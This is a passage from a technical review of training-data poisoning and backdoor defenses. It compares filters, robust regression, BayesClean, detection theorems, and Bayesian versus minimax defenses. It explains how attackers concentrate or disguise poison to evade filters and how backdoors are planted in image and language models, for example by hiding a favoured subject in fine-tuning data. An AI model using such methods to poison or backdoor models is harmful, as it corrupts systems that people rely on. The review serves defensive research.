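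An attacker can evade a k-NN filter, and usually an SVD filter, by concentrating the poison in a few places. In the 100-score example, the ten poisoned scores near 6 are each other's nearest neighbors. A k-NN filter that discards five scores would discard clean ones from the thin tails and keep all the poison, leaving a mean of about 0.63. Koh and colleagues proved that concentration need not weaken an attack. Against the classifiers they studied, and for a fixed convex region of permitted examples, two distinct points (one per class) can achieve whatever a larger variety of points can. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but an attacker can avoid this by adding a little random noise to the copies.

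The L2 and slab scores depend on the class centers, which 3% poison barely moves, so the attacker can treat the cutoff as fixed and search for the most harmful points inside it. The loss score is harder to evade because it depends on the model, which the poison changes. In two of the three attacks, the attacker first chooses a decoy model that does badly on the test data but fits the clean training data fairly well. The attacker then looks for poison that fits the decoy and pulls the defender's model toward the decoy. If this works, the poison has a low loss by the time the defender measures it.

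| Dataset | Test error, no poison | Test error, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Enron emails (spam or not) | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB reviews | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish photographs | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 digits | 1% | little change |

Steinhardt and colleagues had already certified similar filters for the two image datasets. Koh and colleagues suspect that the text datasets are easier to attack because they have more dimensions and their classes are harder to separate, but they leave the question open. Decoys made a large difference. Without one, an otherwise similar attack on Enron reached only 10% against the loss filter.

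These attackers had the advantage of knowing the clean data, the test data and the training procedure. The loss filter removed much of the damage when the defender used a training algorithm or loss function the attackers didn't expect. A person might also have noticed the poison, because word counts that pass a statistical filter may not correspond to a grammatical email.

Better outlier detectors may not solve the problem. Koh and colleagues point out that for many distributions, including the normal, even a perfect model of the clean data cannot stop an adversary from skewing averages. In the 100-score example, the defender knows the exact shape of the clean distribution and still faces the 0.14 floor.

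Filters for language-model data have also performed poorly. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on 100 poisoned records mixed with 5,040 harmless ones. Most configurations caught no poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 would mean flagging all the poison and nothing else. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), discarding the half of the training data with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poison, about as much as discarding half at random. Filters can catch undisguised poison, though. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), which made no attempt at stealth, a standard quality classifier rated every poisoned text as low quality.

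### Trading damage for stealth in regression

Koh and colleagues treated detection as a hard limit. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, in their January 2026 study of regression, let the attacker trade damage against the risk of detection by maximizing

α × damage − (1 − α) × detectability

Damage is the model's mean squared error on clean validation data. For detectability, they draw two lines parallel to the clean regression line, one residual standard deviation σ above it and one below. They measure the poison's average squared error from each line and multiply the two. For a single point at a vertical distance r from the clean line, the product is proportional to (r² − σ²)², which is zero when r is σ or −σ. An attacker who cared only about stealth would therefore put each point one standard deviation from the line. If the noise is normal, about 32% of honest points lie further out than that.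 (The attack also rescales the two terms so that neither swamps the other.)

With α = 1, the attacker cares only about damage. With α = 0.3, the poison is stealthy but still harmful, and with α = 0.1, stealth dominates. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defense, and replaces up to 45% of the training records. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues justify such high fractions with the example of industrial sensors, which often come from a few suppliers and share the same vulnerabilities. An attacker who can compromise one sensor can therefore compromise many with little extra effort.

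| Dataset | Subject | Training records | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Interest rates on peer-to-peer loans | 3,361 | 88 |
| Heart Disease | Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 |
| Boston Housing | House prices | 253 | 13 |
| Appliances | Energy use of appliances | 9,868 | 16 |

They measured each defense by its gain:

gain = 100% × (error without defense − error with defense) / error without defense

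If the error without a defense is 0.50, a defense that lowers it to 0.40 has a gain of 20%, and one that raises it to 0.60 has a gain of −20%.

With α = 0.1, most defenses did worse than no defense. Even with α = 1, where poison is easiest to see, some defenses helped only when the poison made up less than about 15% of the data. Huber regression, which limits the influence of points with large errors, did badly across different values of α on every dataset except Appliances. Most defenses were also inadequate against stealthy attacks on small neural networks.

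Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think TRIM and similar methods fail because enough poison pulls the fitted line toward the poisoned points. Clean points can then have larger errors than poisoned ones, so a filter that removes the points with the largest errors removes the wrong ones. In a synthetic example, TRIM began to miss poison at around 24% contamination, even though it was given the exact number of poisoned points.

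Two details make the results less alarming. Stealthy attacks did less damage to undefended models, so a negative gain at α = 0.1 is a percentage of a smaller error. The researchers also set the rival defenses that need a preset rejection rate, including TRIM and SEVER, to reject 40% of the points at every level of poisoning. With little or no poison, this discards a lot of good data, which may account for some of the harm. It is less likely to explain failures at high levels of poisoning, where 40% is closer to the actual fraction of poisoned points.

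### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defense of their own, BayesClean, that doesn't need an assumed fraction of poison. It works as follows:

1. Model each target as y = xᵀw plus normal noise with variance 1/β, where x holds the record's features and w the weights. Give the weights a normal prior centered on zero with variance 1/λ.
2. Learn β and λ from the training data, poison included.
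3. Compute the posterior for the weights, which is normal with some mean μ and covariance Σ.
4. Predict every training record's target. The prediction has mean μᵀx and variance s² = 1/β + xᵀΣx, where the first term is noise and the second is uncertainty about the weights.
5. Keep records whose target is within 0.5s of the prediction, flag those between 0.5s and 1.5s, and reject the rest.
6. Train the final model on the records that remain.

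(The printed rule compares |y| with |μᵀx + cs|, where c is 0.5 or 1.5. This isn't an interval around the prediction, but the accompanying description makes clear that an interval is what they intend.)

More data ordinarily narrows the predictive interval until its width reflects only the noise. Poison that lies off the clean line increases the model's errors, so the noise estimate, s, rises and the interval widens. In the 100-score example, s is 1 for clean data, about 1.05 under quiet poison, and about 2.03 under loud poison.

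Above roughly 20–30% contamination, BayesClean beat most of the other defenses, even when the attacker tried to be stealthy, and its gain sometimes rose as poison was added. With less poison and an attacker who ignored stealth, it was only competitive. On neural networks it was competitive in most cases, but its gain was sometimes negative.

One possible reason for BayesClean's advantage is that it fits the data only once. TRIM refits repeatedly, so an early mistake can grow, as it did under quiet poison in the 100-score example. Another possible reason is that BayesClean discards more data. In the experiments, the researchers rejected the flagged records too, so they kept only those within 0.5s. With normal noise, that keeps about 38% of a clean dataset. The defender chooses the width of the interval instead of a fraction to reject, but the two choices have much the same effect when the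 data are clean.

The 100 scores show how much the width matters. If we treat the mean as a regression without inputs and ignore sampling noise, one pass of the filter gives these errors.

| Poison | No filter | Keep scores within 0.5s | Keep scores within 1.5s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, at 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Loud, at 6 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.02 |

The narrow interval removes all the poison in both cases, but most of the error remains because the interval is centered on the poisoned mean, and so the honest scores it keeps are centered near that mean too. The wide interval handles loud poison well, but it keeps the quiet poison and discards mostly low honest scores.

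An attacker who knew the width could therefore choose conspicuous poison against the narrow interval and subtle poison against the wide one. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues optimized the poison against an undefended model, so no defense in the study, including BayesClean, faced an attack tailored to it. They also fixed the two thresholds in advance and used the same values for every dataset and level of poisoning. Their results are good evidence against the older defenses, which failed even without a tailored attack, but weaker evidence for BayesClean.

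### Whether a backdoor is different from a feature

It can be unclear what a filter for backdoors should look for. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Each poisoned picture was still a plausible, correctly labeled photograph of a cat, but models trained on these pictures tended to classify anything with a hat as a cat.

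ImageNet also contains backdoors that nobody planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a model classify the picture as "tennis ball". A filter that searched for hats used as triggers would have no obvious way to distinguish them from tennis balls, although the tennis-ball pictures are legitimate data.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every backdoor defense makes an assumption, whether or not its designers state it, and that each assumption can fail.

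| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples look different inside the trained network | An attacker designs poison that the network represents like clean data |
| The trigger is small or has a particular form | An attacker uses a natural object, such as a hat |
| Poison doesn't help the model classify clean examples | An attacker uses correctly labeled poison |
| Every feature the model needs is in more records than an attacker can change | Real data contain important features that are rare |

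The last assumption is the one behind partition and vote.

They prefer to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is strong if adding one more training example that contains it greatly changes the model's output on other examples that contain it. To measure this, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated how each training image affected the predictions for every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly supported one another's predictions, removed the 10% of images that appeared most often in these groups, and retrained the model on the rest.

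In one test, the attacker stamped a trigger on 1.5% of the images and changed their labels. The undefended model classified only 20% of triggered images correctly. A filter based on robust statistics raised this to 31%. A new method, which removes the strongest feature, raised it to 85%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 87% to 85%. Across eight attacks, the new method restored accuracy on triggered images to at least 83%. An older method, which assumes that poison doesn't help with clean examples, did slightly better on six attacks but reached only 71% on another.

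An attacker could respond with a weaker trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues answer that some natural feature would then make a better backdoor, so a defense would have no reason to single out the planted one. This is reasonable as a point about definitions, but it wouldn't reassure a defender who deleted clean pictures of tennis balls and left the attacker's trigger in the data.

### Later answers

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) formalized the argument in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. Their detector must decide whether a training set contains a backdoor, and must work for every clean distribution and every sufficiently different poison distribution. They prove that if there are infinitely many possible records, then for any such detector, some attack reduces it to guessing, even if it is given the exact clean distribution.

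If the number of possible records is finite, detection requires a training set that grows roughly with the square root of that number. Suppose the clean and poison distributions are at least 0.9 apart in total variation distance and the detector may be wrong 5% of the time. By their formula, it needs at least

- about 490 records if each consists of 20 yes-or-no answers
- about 15,700 records if each consists of 30 such answers
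- more than 10¹¹⁷ records if each is an image of 784 black or white pixels.

The theorem covers detectors that must handle any attack on any kind of data. Real photographs are far more regular than arbitrary patterns of pixels, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific settings. They also complain that almost all researchers test detectors only on backdoored models, so the rate of false alarms on clean models is unknown.

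If the poison distribution is also known, detection becomes an ordinary statistical test between two known alternatives. Such a test may show that a dataset contains poison without showing which records to remove. Suppose clean scores come from Normal(0, 1) and poisoned ones from Normal(0.5, 1). If both kinds are equally common, the best possible rule labels a single score correctly only 60% of the time. But if 1,000 scores are either all clean or all poisoned, a test on their average is almost always right.

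Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, describe an attack on language models that uses poison designed to look clean. They instructed one model to favor a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom, while writing short answers to ordinary questions. They then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the subject and fine-tuned other models on the rest. Many of these models came to favor the subject too. None of 11 defenses applied to the data reliably stopped this, including a filter given exact details of the attack and a model that paraphrased every answer.

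The main datasets in that study were entirely poisoned, so the filters had no clean majority to compare the poison with. The attack also weakened as the share of poisoned records fell, so diluting the data with clean records should help. The gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues depended instead on the number of poisoned records.

### Information from outside the dataset

Defenders who can't find poison in the data alone may have other information, such as a trusted subset of records they know to be clean. Nelson and colleagues used one in a defense that adds each new record to the trusted data and rejects it if the model changes too much. In the regression study, the DUTI method looked for the records with the most influence on errors in a trusted set. It generally worked well, but not on Boston Housing, where it had only eight trusted records.

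A small trusted set gives little protection against quiet poison. Ten trusted scores from Normal(θ, 1) estimate θ with a typical error of 0.32, larger than the 0.15 bias the defender needs to detect. The defender would need about 31 trusted scores to estimate θ as accurately as the plain mean of all 100 scores does under quiet poison. Koh and colleagues point out that a defender with many more than that could ignore the untrusted data. They also warn that attackers may get poison into the trusted set, and that a strict filter may reject honest records because they differ from the trusted ones.

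Defenders can also use trusted data after training. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists several defenses that use a small clean set to detect a poisoned model or repair it. But *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) finds that further training on clean data removes some backdoors completely while others survive.

The source of each record can be more informative than the record itself. Suppose the 100 scores came from ten accounts with ten scores each, and one account supplied all the quiet poison, spread out around 1.5 so that no single score looked odd. That account's average would be 1.5, which an honest account would reach only about one time in a million, so the defender could discard the whole account. If the attacker instead controlled one score in each account, every account's average would rise by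 only about 0.15, which is well within the noise. Knowing the source therefore helps most when fake accounts are expensive or when the attacker has compromised only a few sources.

Knowing when data was collected can help in the same way. Koh and colleagues describe a 2008 defense whose designers expected an attack to appear only in short periods of a long training record. An attacker willing to wait could spread the poison over a longer time.

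The remaining option is to model the attacker, which can supply the poison distribution that a general detector lacks. A defender who knows the attacker's aim can also look for its effects in the trained model. Draganov and colleagues found that questioning the trained models sometimes exposed attacks that every filter had missed, although this worked less well when the behavior appeared only in response to a trigger. They recommend combining such audits with records of where the data came from and checks on the dataset as a whole.

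## Whether knowledge of the attacker's goals improves the defense

A defender with the right probabilities for the attacker's goals can do at least as well on average as one who prepares for the worst case. But the probabilities may be wrong, and attackers may change tactics when they find out what the defender expects.

### What follows from the definitions

Let L(δ, t) be the loss of defense δ against attacker type t, and let π(t) be the true probability of that type. If δ_B is the Bayes defense under these probabilities and δ_M is the minimax defense, then

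Σ π(t) L(δ_B, t) ≤ Σ π(t) L(δ_M, t) ≤ max L(δ_M, t) ≤ max L(δ_B, t)

The first inequality holds because no defense has a smaller average loss than δ_B, the second because an average can't exceed a maximum, and the third because no defense has a smaller maximum loss than δ_M. So the Bayes defense is at least as good as δ_M on average, but it can do much worse against a particular type of attacker.

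In the 100-score example, a defender who assigns a 90% probability to quiet poison that raises the scores, and 10% to no attack, subtracts 0.135 from the plain mean. If an attacker could also lower the mean by 0.15, the minimax correction is zero, because any other correction makes the error larger in one direction. Ignoring sampling noise, the errors are as follows.

| Correction | Scores raised | No attack | Scores lowered |
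|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (minimax) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.135 (Bayes) | 0.015 | 0.135 | 0.285 |

If an attacker lowers the scores, the correction nearly doubles the error.

Knowledge of goals can also help a minimax defender, who uses no probabilities. If the defender knows that nobody wants to lower the scores, the mean is too high by between 0 and 0.15. Subtracting the minimax correction of 0.075 reduces the worst-case error from 0.15 to 0.075. The minimax defender must rule out a goal completely to gain this benefit, whereas a Bayesian can also benefit from knowing that a goal is unlikely.

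A Bayesian who thinks raising and lowering are equally likely would choose a correction of zero, as the minimax defender does. In this example, then, using minimax is equivalent to acting on that prior, which is the most pessimistic one.

### Wrong probabilities

Suppose quiet poison raises the scores with probability p and lowers them with probability r. Subtracting c from the mean changes the mean squared error by

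c² − 0.3c(p − r)

This is negative, so the correction helps, when c is less than 0.3(p − r), which is twice the best correction. A correction of 0.135 therefore helps only if p − r is above 0.45.

Misjudging the direction of an attack is more dangerous than misjudging whether there will be one. If the attacker either raises the scores or does nothing, the correction helps whenever the attacker raises them more than 45% of the time. A defender who believed the figure was 90% could be wrong by a factor of almost two and still benefit. If the attacker always acts but sometimes lowers the scores, the correction helps only when the attacker raises them more than about 72% of the time.

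The defender could also use the median. Under quiet poison, its typical error, including sampling noise, is 0.19 whether the attacker raises or lowers the scores. The corrected mean has a typical error of 0.10 if the attacker raises the scores and 0.30 if the attacker lowers them. If an attacker is always present, the corrected mean has a smaller mean squared error than the median when the attacker raises the scores in more than about two thirds of cases.

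A defender needs quite a lot of evidence to be confident of this. If nine of ten past attacks raised the scores, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 56% to almost 100%. If 45 of 50 did, it runs from about 78% to 97%. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior on this share would subtract 0.10 after seeing the ten attacks, compared with 0.12 if the share were known to be 90%. The smaller correction partly allows for the limited evidence, but it still assumes that future attackers will resemble past ones.

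### What the attacker sees

A related theoretical question is whether it helps a defender to know that the attacker can't see the clean data. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) compares such oblivious adversaries with adaptive ones, which can see the data. For each kind of corruption, the paper examines whether an algorithm that works against the oblivious adversary can be turned into one that works about equally well against the adaptive one.

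Some algorithms need changing to withstand an adaptive adversary. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin a million times and reports whether the number of heads is a multiple of 100, which happens about 1% of the time. An oblivious adversary who corrupts a small share of the tosses can hardly change this probability. An adaptive adversary can count the heads and then alter at most 50 tosses to get a multiple of 100 every time.

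The remedy is to collect many more tosses than the program needs, let the adversary corrupt them, and run the program on a random subset. The adversary can still control the total number of heads but doesn't know which tosses the program will use. Blanc and colleagues proved that this works against adversaries who can only add records, so Huber's model is equivalent to its adaptive version if the defender can collect enough data. They also proved that an algorithm needs no change if it uses the data only through approximate averages. As far as they knew, every algorithm with a proof of robustness to adversarial noise could be written in this form.

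Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, extended the result to deletions, replacements and changed labels. If the original algorithm uses n records, the new one needs a sample of order

n⁴ (ln d)² / τ⁴

where d is the largest number of values that any record could end up with, and τ is the permitted difference between the two algorithms' probabilities of success. For an adversary who can only delete, d is 2, because each record either stays or goes. Even then, with n = 100 and τ = 0.1, the formula gives about 500 billion records, apart from an unknown constant.

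Much smaller samples may be enough in practice, but some increase is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant consider estimating how many different values a source produces, when all are equally likely and there are at most a million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, about 1,000 draws are enough if the adversary deletes records without seeing the sample, but about a million are needed if the adversary sees it. With 1,000 draws, the main clue is how many values appear more than once, and an adversary who sees the sample can delete the repeats. The equivalence can also fail completely if records can take infinitely many values. Later researchers found a learning problem of this kind that a finite sample can solve against an oblivious adversary but not an adaptive one.

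Blanc and Valiant conclude that keeping a dataset private doesn't make it much more robust than publishing it. But their result doesn't show that knowing the attacker's goals is equally unhelpful. The two attackers they compare differ in what they see, but both can make any corruption within the budget, and the guarantees cover the most harmful one. An attacker who wants a high mean and one who wants a low mean may both be unable to see the data, but the defender's best corrections for them have opposite signs.

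### Games with a prior over attackers

In *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013) modeled regression as a game in which the learner has only a prior over the adversary's objective. They worked out when the game has a single Bayesian equilibrium, and compared the equilibrium strategy with Nash, minimax and ordinary linear regression in experiments.

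In *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021) extended the theory from squared error to other smooth, convex loss functions. Like Banks and colleagues, they argue that preparing for the worst case can be too pessimistic, because an attacker's aims are often not the exact opposite of the defender's.

In a one-dimensional version of the game, the learner predicts wx from an input x, and the adversary moves the input to x̄ to bring the prediction closer to a target z. The adversary minimizes

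k(wx̄ − z)² + (x̄ − x)²

where k measures how much the adversary cares about the target compared with the cost of moving the input. The best choice is x̄ = (x + kwz)/(1 + kw²). If w = 1, x = 10 and z = 0, an adversary with k = 0.1 moves the input only to 9.1, while one with k = 1 moves it to 5. The learner doesn't know k, so it chooses w to do well on average over the prior for k, taking these responses into account.

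*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Loiseau and Roussillon, 2021) applies the same idea to classification, where an attacker with an unknown objective generates the data in one of the two classes. In the regression game, the learner trains on clean data and the adversary changes the inputs that arrive later, so results for such games don't show how well a prior over goals protects against poisoning.

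### Meta-Stackelberg defenses

The experiments closest to poisoning come from federated learning, where many devices train a shared model. Each device trains on its own data and sends a central server only a proposed update to the model. An attacker who controls some of the devices can poison their data or send false updates directly.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Stackelberg Game*, give the server a prior over attacker types. A type consists of an objective, an attack method, and details such as the trigger and target label of a backdoor. In an ordinary Bayesian Stackelberg game, the server would commit to the defense with the best average result, given each type's best response. The researchers object that this defense stays fixed even though an attack reveals information about the attacker. They instead look for a defense that can adapt quickly, and prepare it in simulation:

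1. Draw several attacker types from the prior.
2. For each type, briefly adapt the current defense to that type.
3. Train an attacker of that type to pursue its objective as well as it can against the adapted defense.
4. Adjust the original defense so that its adapted versions do better against these attackers, and repeat.

The server then continues to adapt the defense during real training. It needs a small set of trusted data (200 images in the CIFAR-10 experiments) to build the simulation.

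The main experiments used 100 devices and the CIFAR-10 photographs. In two of the attacks, IPM and LMP, the attacker controlled 10 devices and sent false updates to ruin the model. The other two, BFL and DBA, plant a backdoor. The attacker controlled five devices in BFL and 20 in DBA, which splits the trigger between devices. The table gives the model's accuracy, followed by the share of triggered images that received the attacker's label. The fixed defense combines FLTrust, which uses trusted data to evaluate updates, with NeuroClip, which limits the activity of neurons in the trained network.

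| Attack | No defense | FLTrust and NeuroClip | Adaptive defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71%, 10% | 71%, 11% | 71%, 10% |
| IPM | 14%, 3% | 67%, 10% | 69%, 6% |
| LMP | 11%, 12% | 71%, 10% | 71%, 4% |
| BFL | 71%, 100% | 71%, 11% | 71%, 1% |
| DBA | 70%, 78% | 66%, 99% | 67%, 28% |
| IPM and BFL | 31%, 82% | 68%, 3% | 69%, 0% |
| LMP and DBA | 11%, 18% | 60%, 84% | 69%, 21% |

The adaptive defense matched or beat the fixed one in every row of the table, with the largest improvement against DBA. But these results come from a simpler version of the method that skips step 3 and trains against fixed attacks. Its training included all four attacks in the table, so the results show how well the defense works when it has already trained against the attacker's method.

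The experiments by Li and colleagues don't isolate the value of the prior, because the adaptive defense changes its settings every round while the competing defenses don't. The researchers report that preparation and adaptation each failed without the other. They didn't compare their prior with a deliberately wrong one, or with preparation for a single worst-case attacker.

Attacks that the defender hadn't prepared for are a better test. When the attacker used reinforcement learning to respond to the defense, the simpler version adapted slowly on handwritten digits and failed to adapt on CIFAR-10. The full version had trained only against such attackers, yet it adapted quickly to LMP and did only slightly worse than a version that had also trained on LMP. Training against strong attackers seems to have prepared the defense for weaker ones, which is closer to worst-case reasoning than to forecasting.

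The defense was much less effective when the server lacked information about the backdoor. When the server knew both the trigger and the target label and trained on the devices' real data, it eliminated the backdoor with little loss of accuracy. When it knew the trigger but not the label, the results were unstable because it sometimes defended against the wrong label. When it knew the label but not the trigger, the backdoor still worked on nearly half of triggered images at the end of training. In these last two cases, the server did better when it tried to reconstruct the devices' data and the trigger during training. These results suggest that knowing details of the attacker's goal improves the defense, and that a defender can learn some of them during the attack.

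The theory behind the method covers fewer attacker goals than the experiments do. Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges if the attacker's reward falls in fixed proportion as the defender's rises, and if that proportion is the same for every type of attacker. This assumption is natural for an attacker who wants to ruin the model, but it doesn't fit one who plants a backdoor and wants the model to stay accurate on everything else.

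Outside federated learning, Arce and colleagues compare a probabilistic model of the attacker with adversarial training, which prepares a model for the worst permitted change to each input. They report that the probabilistic approach was more robust and gave more accurate probabilities, but they studied attacks on models already in use, not training-data poisoning. None of these experiments compares an ARA forecast with a robust estimator on the same poisoned training data. That comparison would need to include attackers whom the defender's prior describes badly, because a robust estimator should have the advantage against them.

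### Inferring the attacker from attacks

A defender may be able to use evidence from earlier attacks instead of guessing about the attacker. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) describes an attacker by their beliefs about the defender's model, the changes they can make, and their goals. Its method searches for the combination whose best attacks are closest to the ones the defender has observed.

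Choi and colleagues prove that a defender can't identify the attacker from an observed attack on a linear model. If the defender fixes any two of the attacker's three characteristics, some value of the third will make the observed attack the best choice. The poison scores of 1.5 in the 100-score example are similarly ambiguous. The attacker might choose them because they believe the defender will remove anything higher, because the system accepts only moderate values, or because they want only a small rise in the mean.

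In experiments with linear models, SHERLOC reproduced the observed attacks almost perfectly but often revealed little about the attacker. Given extra information about the attacker's capabilities, it recovered them exactly on artificial data with two features, but with 16 features it scored only 0.07, where 1 means exact recovery and 0 means no improvement on the initial guess.

With polynomial models, the best attack varies from one input to another, so each attack adds information. On artificial data, SHERLOC recovered the attacker's objectives and capabilities almost exactly but recovered beliefs poorly. With 12 features, increasing the number of observed attacks from 100 to 5,000 raised the score for beliefs only from about 0.47 to 0.50.

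Choi and colleagues then used the inferred attackers to train defenses, and measured the result by

gain = (inferred − baseline) / (true − baseline)

where each term is the performance of a defense built for the inferred attacker, the initial guess or the true attacker. The gain was between 0.89 and 1.00 when SHERLOC inferred the attacker's beliefs, and between 0.72 and 1.05 when it inferred the objective. Defenses that received the same background information about the objective, but no observed attacks, had a gain of only 0.15 to 0.20. In one test with handwritten digits, SHERLOC learned almost nothing about the attacker's true beliefs, but still provided at least 95% of the benefit of knowing them.

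Part of the explanation is that attackers who behave alike call for the same defense. But they may stop behaving alike once the defense changes. If the defender in the 100-score example stopped removing loud poison, an attacker who had only been avoiding the filter would switch to scores of 6, while one who wanted a small rise would carry on as before.

The gain is a share of the improvement that perfect knowledge would bring, and that improvement was often modest. On the digits and a breast cancer dataset, building the defense for the true attacker raised the model's probability for the correct answer by only 0.02 to 0.065. On energy data, it raised R², the share of variation the model explains, by 0.14. For knowledge of the attacker's capabilities, the possible improvement was generally too small to measure a gain reliably.

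SHERLOC deals only with attacks during operation, and Choi and colleagues leave training-time attacks to future work. The defender in their experiments sees each attack together with the clean input it changed. A defender with poisoned training data usually has only the corrupted dataset, so inferring the attacker should be harder.

### Attackers who learn what the defender expects

A defender's forecast of an attack can become wrong once the attacker learns of it. Rios Insua and colleagues point out that an attacker who moves second has time to observe the defender's system and learn how it behaves. This knowledge makes no difference to an attacker who wants a high mean, but a vandal, who wants only to make the error large, will use it to push against the defender's correction.

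The defender can assign probabilities to the attackers' possible goals and then work out how each type of attacker would respond to the defense. Suppose 80% of attackers want a high mean and 20% are vandals. While the defender uses the plain mean, half of the vandals raise the scores and half lower them, so 90% of past attacks will have raised the mean and 10% will have lowered it.

A defender who treats this record as a forecast subtracts 0.15 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.12 and expects a mean squared error of 0.0081, ignoring sampling noise. Once the vandals learn of the correction, all of them lower the scores, and the mean squared error is

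0.8 × 0.03² + 0.2 × 0.27² = 0.0153

This error is nearly twice what the defender expected, though still below the 0.0225 without a correction. A defender who anticipates the vandals' response subtracts 0.15 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.09, which gives a mean squared error of 0.0144. The vandals gain nothing by learning this defender's prior, because the defender assumed that they know the correction. If at least half the attackers were vandals, the best correction would be zero.

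This approach protects the defender from attackers who learn the prior, but it still depends on the prior being right. A patient vandal could make the prior wrong by raising the scores for a long time, so that the defender thinks the attacker wants a high mean. The vandal could then lower the scores when the estimate matters most.

### Compromises between Bayes and minimax

A defender who has some confidence in a prior can use it without relying on it completely. Suppose again that an attacker is always present, and that the defender believes there is an 80% chance the attacker will raise the scores and a 20% chance the attacker will lower them. The following table compares five rules for choosing the correction.

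| Rule | Correction | Error if raised | Error if lowered | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| Set of priors | 0.030 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.0180 |
| Risk aversion | 0.032 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.0178 |
| Worst-case cap | 0.050 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.0160 |
| Bayes | 0.090 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.0144 |

A defender who can't settle on one prior can use a set of them and choose the defense with the smallest expected loss under the least favorable prior in the set. Statisticians call this gamma-minimax. The table assumes that the probability of raising is between 60% and 90%. The least favorable value for any positive correction is 60%, so the defender subtracts 0.15 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.03. If the set included 50%, the correction would be zero. With only one prior in the set, gamma-minimax is the same as the Bayes rule.

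The defender can also minimize the expected loss subject to a cap on the worst-case loss. If the defender will tolerate an error of at most 0.20, the correction can't be above 0.05. A correction of 0.05 brings 80% of the full Bayes correction's reduction in expected squared error, but only 56% of its increase in worst-case error. The first part of a correction brings most of the reduction in expected error, so a defender can often make the correction smaller and lose little of the benefit.

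Risk aversion gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, studies games in which each side has its own attitude to risk. One of the measures, rewritten here for losses and applied to attacker types, is

(1/κ) log Σ π(t) exp(κL(δ, t))

where κ is a positive number that sets the degree of risk aversion. When κ is close to zero, this is approximately the expected loss, and as κ grows it approaches the worst-case loss.

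The same quantity can be written as the largest value, over all probability distributions q, of

Σ q(t) L(δ, t) − (1/κ) Σ q(t) log(q(t)/π(t))

The defender therefore prepares for the least favorable probabilities, with a penalty for probabilities far from the prior. The least favorable distribution q is proportional to π(t) exp(κL(δ, t)), so the types that do the most damage get more weight. With κ = 50, the defender in the table acts as if the probability of lowering were 39% instead of 20%.

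Sinha applies such measures to uncertainty about the environment, not about who the attacker is. In experiments based on a wildlife park, more risk-averse poachers spread their attacks over more targets, and the best patrols changed accordingly. A defender may therefore need to estimate the attacker's attitude to risk as well as their goals. Sinha also proves that finding even an approximate equilibrium in these games is NP-hard.

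The three compromises differ most when the defender has overlooked an attack. If the prior gives lowering a probability of zero, its term in the risk formula is also zero, so risk aversion cannot protect against it. A set of priors has the same weakness if every prior in the set rules out lowering. A worst-case cap still limits the damage, because it applies to every attack on the list of permitted attacks, however unlikely, but the defender must have thought of an attack to list it.
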